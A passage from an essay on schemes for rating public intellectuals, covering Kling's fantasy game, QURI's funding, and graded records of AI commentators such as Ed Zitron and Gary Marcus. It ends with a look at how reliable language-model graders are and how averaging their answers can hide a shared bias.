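A commenter on Hanson's *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, a variant of the scheme, doubted that such futures would be fair. The commenter argued that winners shape what later generations admire, so an American who opposed independence in the 1770s might get a less fair hearing today than at the time. The reply was that some biases do last, but most people expect posterity to be fairer than their contemporaries. Hanson suggests testing this by giving several teams of historians the same papers from one or two centuries ago and seeing whether their rankings match. Sempere's researchers did badly on this test, and it would be wise to run it before anyone trades on the results.

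*Time Travel Markets for Intellectual Accounting* is closer to ordinary forecasting. It proposes changing prediction markets, where people bet on events, so that they also reward arguments. A trader would turn an argument into a model, a formal procedure for making predictions, and simpler models would earn more respect. This might give George some credit for the theory of wages that Alice, Bob and Carol used, but it wouldn't help with an essay that implies no prediction.

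### Points for good conduct

In 2021, the economist Arnold Kling turned the comparison with sport into a game. In fantasy baseball, fans pick imaginary teams of real players and score points when those players do well. Kling's *Fantasy Intellectual Teams* proposed doing the same with public intellectuals, because he thought the wrong ones had high status. His first plan had teams of 18 and no scoring system. The game began in April with teams of 15, but that was too much work for the team owners, so he cut the teams to seven for May.

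Kling drew up eight ways for an intellectual to earn points in May:

- making the best case for a view before criticising it, known as steel-manning
- admitting weaknesses in one's own position
- starting a discussion that wins praise from outside one's own political camp
- giving odds on a prediction
- reconsidering an opinion
- summarising the best research on both sides of a specific question
- holding a long, fair debate with an opponent
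- playing devil's advocate in an interview

A judge can look for nearly all of this in the text, without knowing who is right about the minimum wage. This is the scheme's main attraction and also its limit. Kling gave a point for stating odds whether or not the event happened, so a pundit could lead that category despite a terrible Brier score. One reader noticed that writers often mention a weak objection to their own view only to refute it, which looks like admitting a weakness. Another especially wanted to encourage patient defences of unpopular ideas against their critics, and complained that these would earn almost no points.

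Owners had to find the evidence and send it in, and Kling's decisions were final. Kling posted the last figures in *Category Leaders* on 3 June, with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tied for first in steel-manning on ten points each. In *Final Standings*, he announced the winning team, which included the economist Tyler Cowen and the election forecaster Nate Silver, but drew no conclusions about the method. A one-month season is a weak measure of a thinker's quality, since people who happen to publish or give interviews that month have more chances to score.

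### Who rates the raters

In 2020, one commenter pointed out that anyone who designed a rating system would probably be an intellectual too, and asked who would rate the raters. Gooen agreed that this limits how good ratings can get, but said the same problem arises in assessing doctors, engineers or films. His comparison is fair but incomplete, because an academic who rates Haidt may well be a rival or an ally, whereas a film reviewer seldom competes with the director for influence.

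The organisers of the Foretold trial were more specific. In *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, they suggest using several judges, publishing the judges' reasoning, and scoring judges on how well they predict what they themselves will think after more research. That score would expose a careless or erratic judge, but not a consistently unfair one, such as the judge who always takes three points off chatty essays.

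Other commenters worried that intellectuals who rate one another might favour their own side, or people who could help or hurt them, and that a political party that gained control of the ratings could use them to discredit its opponents. One commenter compared the worst case to censorship, because the winning side would decide what counts as being right. Sport has less of this problem, since a player who loses a match can still keep statistics.

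Kling's game shows how easily this could begin. One of his readers suggested testing the scoring rules by picking an intellectual whose views one would like to see gain status, then checking whether that person scored high. Kling wanted praise for a new idea to count only if some of it came from the other camp. This is a sensible safeguard, but he also defined the camps. Several competing raters, as there are for films, would protect readers better than one well-designed official rating, and a commenter who feared political capture recommended this approach.

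Another objection is that vague status is useful. A commenter quoted a claim from an essay on Silicon Valley that groups stay together partly because members don't know exactly where they rank, so more people can feel they belong. Gooen called this a good point. Hanson expected academics to dislike an open ranking of people, so he suggested having historians rate articles and books instead. Anyone could still add up an author's scores, but everyone could treat that as a side issue. This seems a reasonable concession, especially since readers usually have to decide about a particular book.

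### Who pays

Kling's game relied on unpaid work, and a participant thanked him for what must have been a difficult and time-consuming job. More ambitious schemes need money. The Foresight Institute's *Reforming Academic Incentives* outlines a market-based reform much like Hanson's, which would spend $5 million on six years of analysis by six professors, then $100 million to pick ten people using the markets.

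Hanson admits in *Shoulda-Listened Futures* that customers who want better information about intellectuals seem scarce. He would sell to neglected authors instead. An author would pay $20 per work, half to support a market in it and half for a 1% chance that historians will evaluate it. If the second $10 grows by 3% a year above inflation, it becomes about $190 in a century, and since only one work in a hundred gets evaluated, historians would have roughly $19,000 to spend on each. But these authors would be hoping for a high rating, and many might stop paying once they saw the market's opinion of their work.

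QURI relied on donations. In about seven years, a very small staff produced several software tools and more than 90 forum posts, and for the last year the staff was mainly Gooen. In June 2026 he left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He explains in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he had felt constrained by how much computing power QURI could afford, that he had become more concerned that very powerful AI would arrive soon, and that he expected to do more good in the new job. QURI has enough money to keep its main tools running for at least four years. These include Guesstimate and RoastMyPost, which uses language models to review writing.

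Money for new work was harder to find. When someone hoped to raise about $1 million over two years to take over QURI, Gooen replied that fundraising had been "definitely not trivial" even though QURI had mostly asked for much less. Most funders in effective altruism now focus on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, was interested in QURI's kind of work for a while, and the foundation Coefficient Giving later had a forecasting fund, but both funds closed fairly quickly.

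None of these reasons concerns whether ratings of intellectuals work, so QURI's closure is not evidence that they don't. QURI's experiments had used one fact-checker and a handful of researchers. In 2018, Gooen said he might have to keep some estimates private because publishing ones that really matter would easily make people angry.

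## Grading people who comment on AI

In February 2025, Gooen argued that software could soon do much of the strategic thinking now expected from intellectuals. When a reader replied that such "AI intellectuals" would be hard to test, Gooen answered that people should be just as suspicious of most humans, and that he expected most prominent humans to refuse any test. If they refused, their published work could still be checked in lighter ways.

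People who write about AI are good subjects for these checks because the technology changes fast enough to settle some of their claims within a year or two. By 2026 several graders had tried it, usually using a language model for much of the grading.

### From articles to a score

The Hamilton students used the basic method, claim-level grading, by hand in 2011. A grader

1. collects a person's published work
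2. extracts the claims in it
3. drops the claims that nobody could test
4. chooses a date on which to judge the rest
5. marks each one right, partly right or wrong.

Two graders can score the same record very differently without misreporting anything, because each must choose which predictions to count and how to treat late ones. Suppose a commentator made 20 predictions. Four were right but obvious, four were right and surprising, four came true a year late, and eight were wrong. A strict grader drops the obvious ones and counts the late ones as wrong, which gives 4 out of 16, or 25%. A generous grader keeps the obvious ones and counts the late ones as right, which gives 12 out of 20, or 60%.

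The first step caused a dispute in 2022, when the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Garfinkel wanted people to defer less to Yudkowsky's estimates of that risk, and critics replied that his examples were selective. A list of failures can show that somebody was badly wrong about something important, but not how often they were wrong. Even a good forecaster who makes a thousand predictions will get enough of them wrong to fill such a list.

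Extracting predictions is hard because commentators rarely phrase their claims as predictions. A user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, simianwords, collects predictions by the AI sceptic Ed Zitron. In one from 2024, Zitron wrote that he saw "no signs" that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could do significantly more than it already did. If the grader takes this as a prediction that progress would stop, it was wrong. Read literally, it only reports what Zitron had noticed. The first reading seems fairer because Zitron also called the technology inherently limited, but it requires the grader to infer a prediction he didn't state.

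Dropping vague claims also has a drawback. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he at least did not choose whom to grade. He refused to score predictions that something "may" happen. One reader was annoyed that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain while throwing out everything they were uncertain about. On reflection, the reader decided that "may" is worse for a track record than either a confident claim or a probability.

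### Which of Ed Zitron's predictions count

Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) grades the predictions of Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. Luu had found a list of Zitron's failed predictions on Reddit, but worried that its author, who posted it in a forum for AI enthusiasts, might have picked the worst ones. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He sometimes overruled ChatGPT, mostly when it listed a failed prediction that he didn't think Zitron had made.

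One prediction shows how much the third step matters. The Reddit list marked Zitron wrong for expecting OpenAI to collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction was correct, but Luu excluded it because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. The same prediction could therefore be marked wrong, marked right or excluded. Excluding it is the most sensible choice, though it removed a correct prediction from Zitron's record.

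Luu concludes that Zitron was wrong on "roughly everything". Some of his claims would count as wrong under any reasonable grading rules. Zitron called Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini app so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive, but Gemini reached 750 million by the end of the year. He wrote that the company behind the coding tool Cursor had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, although Luu admits someone could still argue that Meta is dying but hasn't died yet.

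Zitron gave no probabilities, so Luu inferred them from his language and put some of the claims at 99.9999% or higher. An insult is weak evidence of such high confidence, but the exact figure hardly changes the scores for these failed predictions. The Brier penalty for a wrong prediction is 1.00 at 99.9999% confidence and 0.90 at 95%.

Luu's tone is scathing, and he was the only grader. He writes that the post almost certainly contains several errors, and that grading well would take a team of people rating the claims independently. ChatGPT and Claude found some minor mistakes before publication. Afterwards, a reader pointed out that a Zitron prediction Luu had applied to GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5, and Luu corrected it.

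Zitron does not seem to have answered the review. He wrote in one of the posts Luu graded that he no longer found it very useful to attach dates to predictions, though he stood by the one he was discussing. After that he made fewer claims that anyone could grade. Luu left out Zitron's claim that progress towards human-level AI will never happen, because events could refute it but never confirm it.

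Some of Zitron's defenders told Luu that Zitron will eventually be proved right. His financial predictions could still come true, because an AI company can still fail. But his claims that models would stop improving after 2024 have already proved wrong. Models have improved enormously since then, and Luu notes that even Zitron admitted in mid-2026 to limited improvement.

### More right than wrong

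Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another prominent critic of the AI industry, fared much better. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt (March 2026), describes a collection of 2,218 claims from all 474 posts that Marcus had published on his Substack newsletter since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT graded the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. The collection is on the code-sharing site GitHub as the Marcus AI Claims Dataset. Because it covers every post, it avoids the suspicion of cherry-picking that Garfinkel's examples raised.

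Marcus did best when he described specific technical faults. According to davegoldblatt, in a Hacker News discussion copied on the website frontpage, the evidence supported 57% of Marcus's 120 claims about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, and contradicted 41% of his 63 claims about an AI bubble. His weakest claims were about deep learning "hitting a wall", which he made more often as the evidence against them grew.

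For these results, Claude judged each claim and stored a verdict without reasons or sources. As a cross-check, ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents from AI companies. No human verified the verdicts. When a commenter asked why Claude had marked a claim about self-driving cars as supported, davegoldblatt admitted that nobody could tell from the data and called the work closer to a "structured first draft" than a final verdict. Another commenter refused to look for errors, saying davegoldblatt should have checked for them first.

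Even if every verdict were correct, the total would mean little. One critic found that many of the claims graded as supported were vague, obvious or matters of opinion, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." A claim like this offsets a failed prediction about the industry's future in the total. Repetition also distorts the total, because a writer who points out 120 times that language models hallucinate has expressed roughly one opinion. A commenter suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim would count for less when Marcus used it to support a false one. This would help, but somebody would have to decide which claims support which.

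The verdict date matters most for Marcus's prediction about the bubble. One commenter asked whether Marcus had ever said when the crash would come. If he hadn't, it was too early in March 2026 to call his prediction contradicted, and a crash in 2027 would reverse the verdict. Verdicts on claims about what AI can't do may instead change from right to wrong. A limitation that was real when Marcus described it, and still real in March, may have disappeared by December. A fair record of such claims would need two verdicts, one for the date of the post and one for today.

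Marcus does not seem to have replied to the dataset either. A year earlier, in a Fortune essay (2025), he had defended his best-known claim, writing that he always knew the gains from scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) could not last, and that the field was furious when he said so in 2022. A commenter on the dataset said that most progress now comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. If so, Marcus may deserve some credit for doubting that scale alone would be enough, but he deserves none for claiming that deep learning had hit a wall, since this kind of reinforcement learning is still deep learning.

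In the same discussion, a user called whattheheckheck made the most direct call to grade more people: "Now do this for every single person with actual power." Another user thought Marcus an uninteresting choice because he has no power over anything. Gooen's institute, QURI, has gone some way towards grading more people by starting to keep the kind of public record he asked for in 2020. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety that QURI launched in 2025 with Gooen in charge, has pages on the records of Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, as well as those of Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run AI companies.

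### Late predictions and partial credit

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids many of these problems by writing predictions that are meant to be graded. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

That is a success rate of 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits get half credit, and 67% if they get full credit. The report does its own grading, gives a reason for each verdict, and advises readers to treat the partial verdicts with suspicion. That advice matters more for the 2025 predictions, because five of the ten were partly right, compared with eight of the 59 earlier ones. For 2025 alone, half credit raises the score from 20% to 45%.

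The authors never revise a verdict, even when a prediction comes true later. In 2018 they predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Their 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model also came true only after its deadline.

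This strictness is right for a forecasting score, since anyone can eventually be right by making enough undated predictions. But predictions that came true late would still help a reader judge whether the authors understand where AI is heading. A second column for "came true later" would serve both purposes.

It is also hard to say whether 48% is good. The authors say that most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition falling through, but only reference forecasts from the time could show that those events were unlikely.

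Two graders can disagree widely about the same predictions. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor famous for predicting very rapid technological progress, cite an accuracy figure of 86% for his predictions. Luu checked the same ones and got 7%. The gap must therefore come from how the predictions were judged, not from which ones were chosen.

The disagreement may come partly from how graders treat late predictions. Luu writes that futurists often count a prediction as correct even when the event took two to twenty times longer than they had said. The disagreement also extends beyond Kurzweil. Linch (2022) introduced Luu's review to the effective altruism forum as a challenge to the writer Holden Karnofsky and the research group Arb, who had judged futurists' records more favorably. A reader who sees only a percentage can't tell which grader was stricter, or whether the strictness was reasonable.

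### Language models as graders

The new statistics that Gooen expected from better AI are now easy to produce. Andrej Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* ranks Hacker News commenters by the grades a language model gave their comments with ten years of hindsight. The top commenter averages an A- over 25 grades. But one comment got an A+ for being "clear-eyed" about the programming languages Go and Rust, and a grade given for good judgement hardly measures foresight.

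In *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, the blogger Daniel Miessler had his own AI system grade him. He discloses the bias and, to counter it, used the stricter grade whenever he and the system disagreed. The first version had ten grading categories and the final one has five. Even an honest grader can change the scale after seeing how it works, as Sempere did when he rated Gooen's research.

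Gooen's own contribution was RoastMyPost, which grades a piece of writing rather than a career. Gooen (2025), in *Announcing RoastMyPost*, describes a website that splits an article into chunks and runs separate checks on them, usually within five minutes. The main ones for judging an intellectual are these:

- Fact Check searches the web for a claim and judges whether it is true.
- Fallacy Check looks for errors of reasoning from a list of common types.
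- Forecast Check finds stated probabilities, makes its own forecast and flags large differences.
- Epistemic Auditor reads the whole article and gives it a numerical score.

Forecast Check comes close to providing the reference forecasts that would make pundits' records comparable, but it only handles yes-or-no predictions that come with a percentage, and Gooen says these are fairly rare in blog posts.

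Gooen wrote that the rate of false alarms was "significant" and that nobody should treat the results as publicly authoritative. Aidan Kankyoku, an early user, found that most of the flags he opened were misunderstandings. One marked a sentence in his introduction as unsupported, though most of the article provided that support. Fact Check's output also said that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimp, apparently because of a mix-up between the number killed and the number alive at one time. Another early user, Anthony DiGiovanni, tried it on drafts about philosophy and found it "excessively allergic" to hedging. A public rating with that fault would penalize writers for admitting uncertainty.

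False alarms do more damage in a rating than in editing. Suppose an article contains 50 factual claims, two of them wrong. A checker that catches both errors and wrongly flags 10% of the true claims will raise about seven flags, five of them mistaken. An author editing a draft can dismiss those five in a few minutes. A public score based on the number of flags would count all seven against the author, and an author who made only ten claims would score better just for having said less.

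These tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models have become much better since. Luu writes that automatic fact checks were nearly useless to him a year earlier and are now "halfway decent". But a better model may not fix mistakes that come from reading an article in chunks, and *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* rules out major changes to RoastMyPost.

Longterm Wiki already publishes automatic ratings of its own pages. Claude gives each substantive page a quality score out of 100, which editors may not set by hand, and marks out of ten on six criteria, including rigour and novelty. The ten-point scale is meant to be harsh, with 7 or more counting as exceptional, yet the wiki's page about itself scored at least 7.5 on four of the six criteria.

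### What averaging can't fix

A single model's verdict is also unstable. The fact-checking company Lenz gave about 1,000 claims to five AI systems and asked them to rate each one True, Mostly True, Misleading or False. For 34% of the claims, at least two systems gave answers two or more steps apart. Pairs of systems agreed 53% to 75% of the time.

Some of this disagreement comes from the labels. The prompt, which a commenter posted under kostaj's *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks* (2026), allowed no explanations. Given the claim that all almonds grow in California, four systems answered False and one answered Misleading, although all five may have agreed about where almonds grow.

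In December 2025 Gooen proposed a way to expose such instability, which he called "opinion fuzzing". The user asks several models the same question in many wordings, with each model playing several roles, such as an expert or a sceptic. Twenty wordings, five models and four roles produce 400 answers. In Gooen's hypothetical example, changing "will this happen?" to "is this achievable?" raises the estimate by 12 percentage points, so the user knows not to rely on either answer alone. At the prices he listed, 400 short answers cost between $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model. Doing this for every claim in the Marcus dataset would have cost between $240 and $8,400.

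The user can then average the answers, which removes errors that point in different directions. Suppose an essay deserves 6 out of 10. Each answer has a random error of about two points, and every model also takes off one point because the author is unknown. If the random errors are independent, the typical total error for *n* answers is √(1 + 4/*n*):

| Answers averaged | Random error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
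|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

After 400 answers, the average is almost exactly 5, which looks very reliable but is still a point too low. Gooen acknowledged that models learn from similar data and that their answers can cluster tightly around a wrong one. In Lenz's study, the pair that agreed most often was Gemini 3 Pro with and without web search, which is one model answering twice. Claude and ChatGPT are less closely related, but if both rate critics of language models too high or too low, their agreement about Marcus would not reveal it.

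Finding a shared bias requires an outside check, and Gooen's 2018 scheme suggests one that would take relatively little time. A person could grade 100 of the 2,218 claims, drawn at random, without seeing the models' verdicts. At ten minutes each, this would take about 17 hours, compared with 370 for all the claims. If the person agreed with the models on 80 of them, the agreement rate for the whole collection would probably lie between 72% and 88%. Having one of Marcus's admirers and one of his critics grade the same 100 claims would be better still, because their disagreements would show which verdicts depend on the grader.
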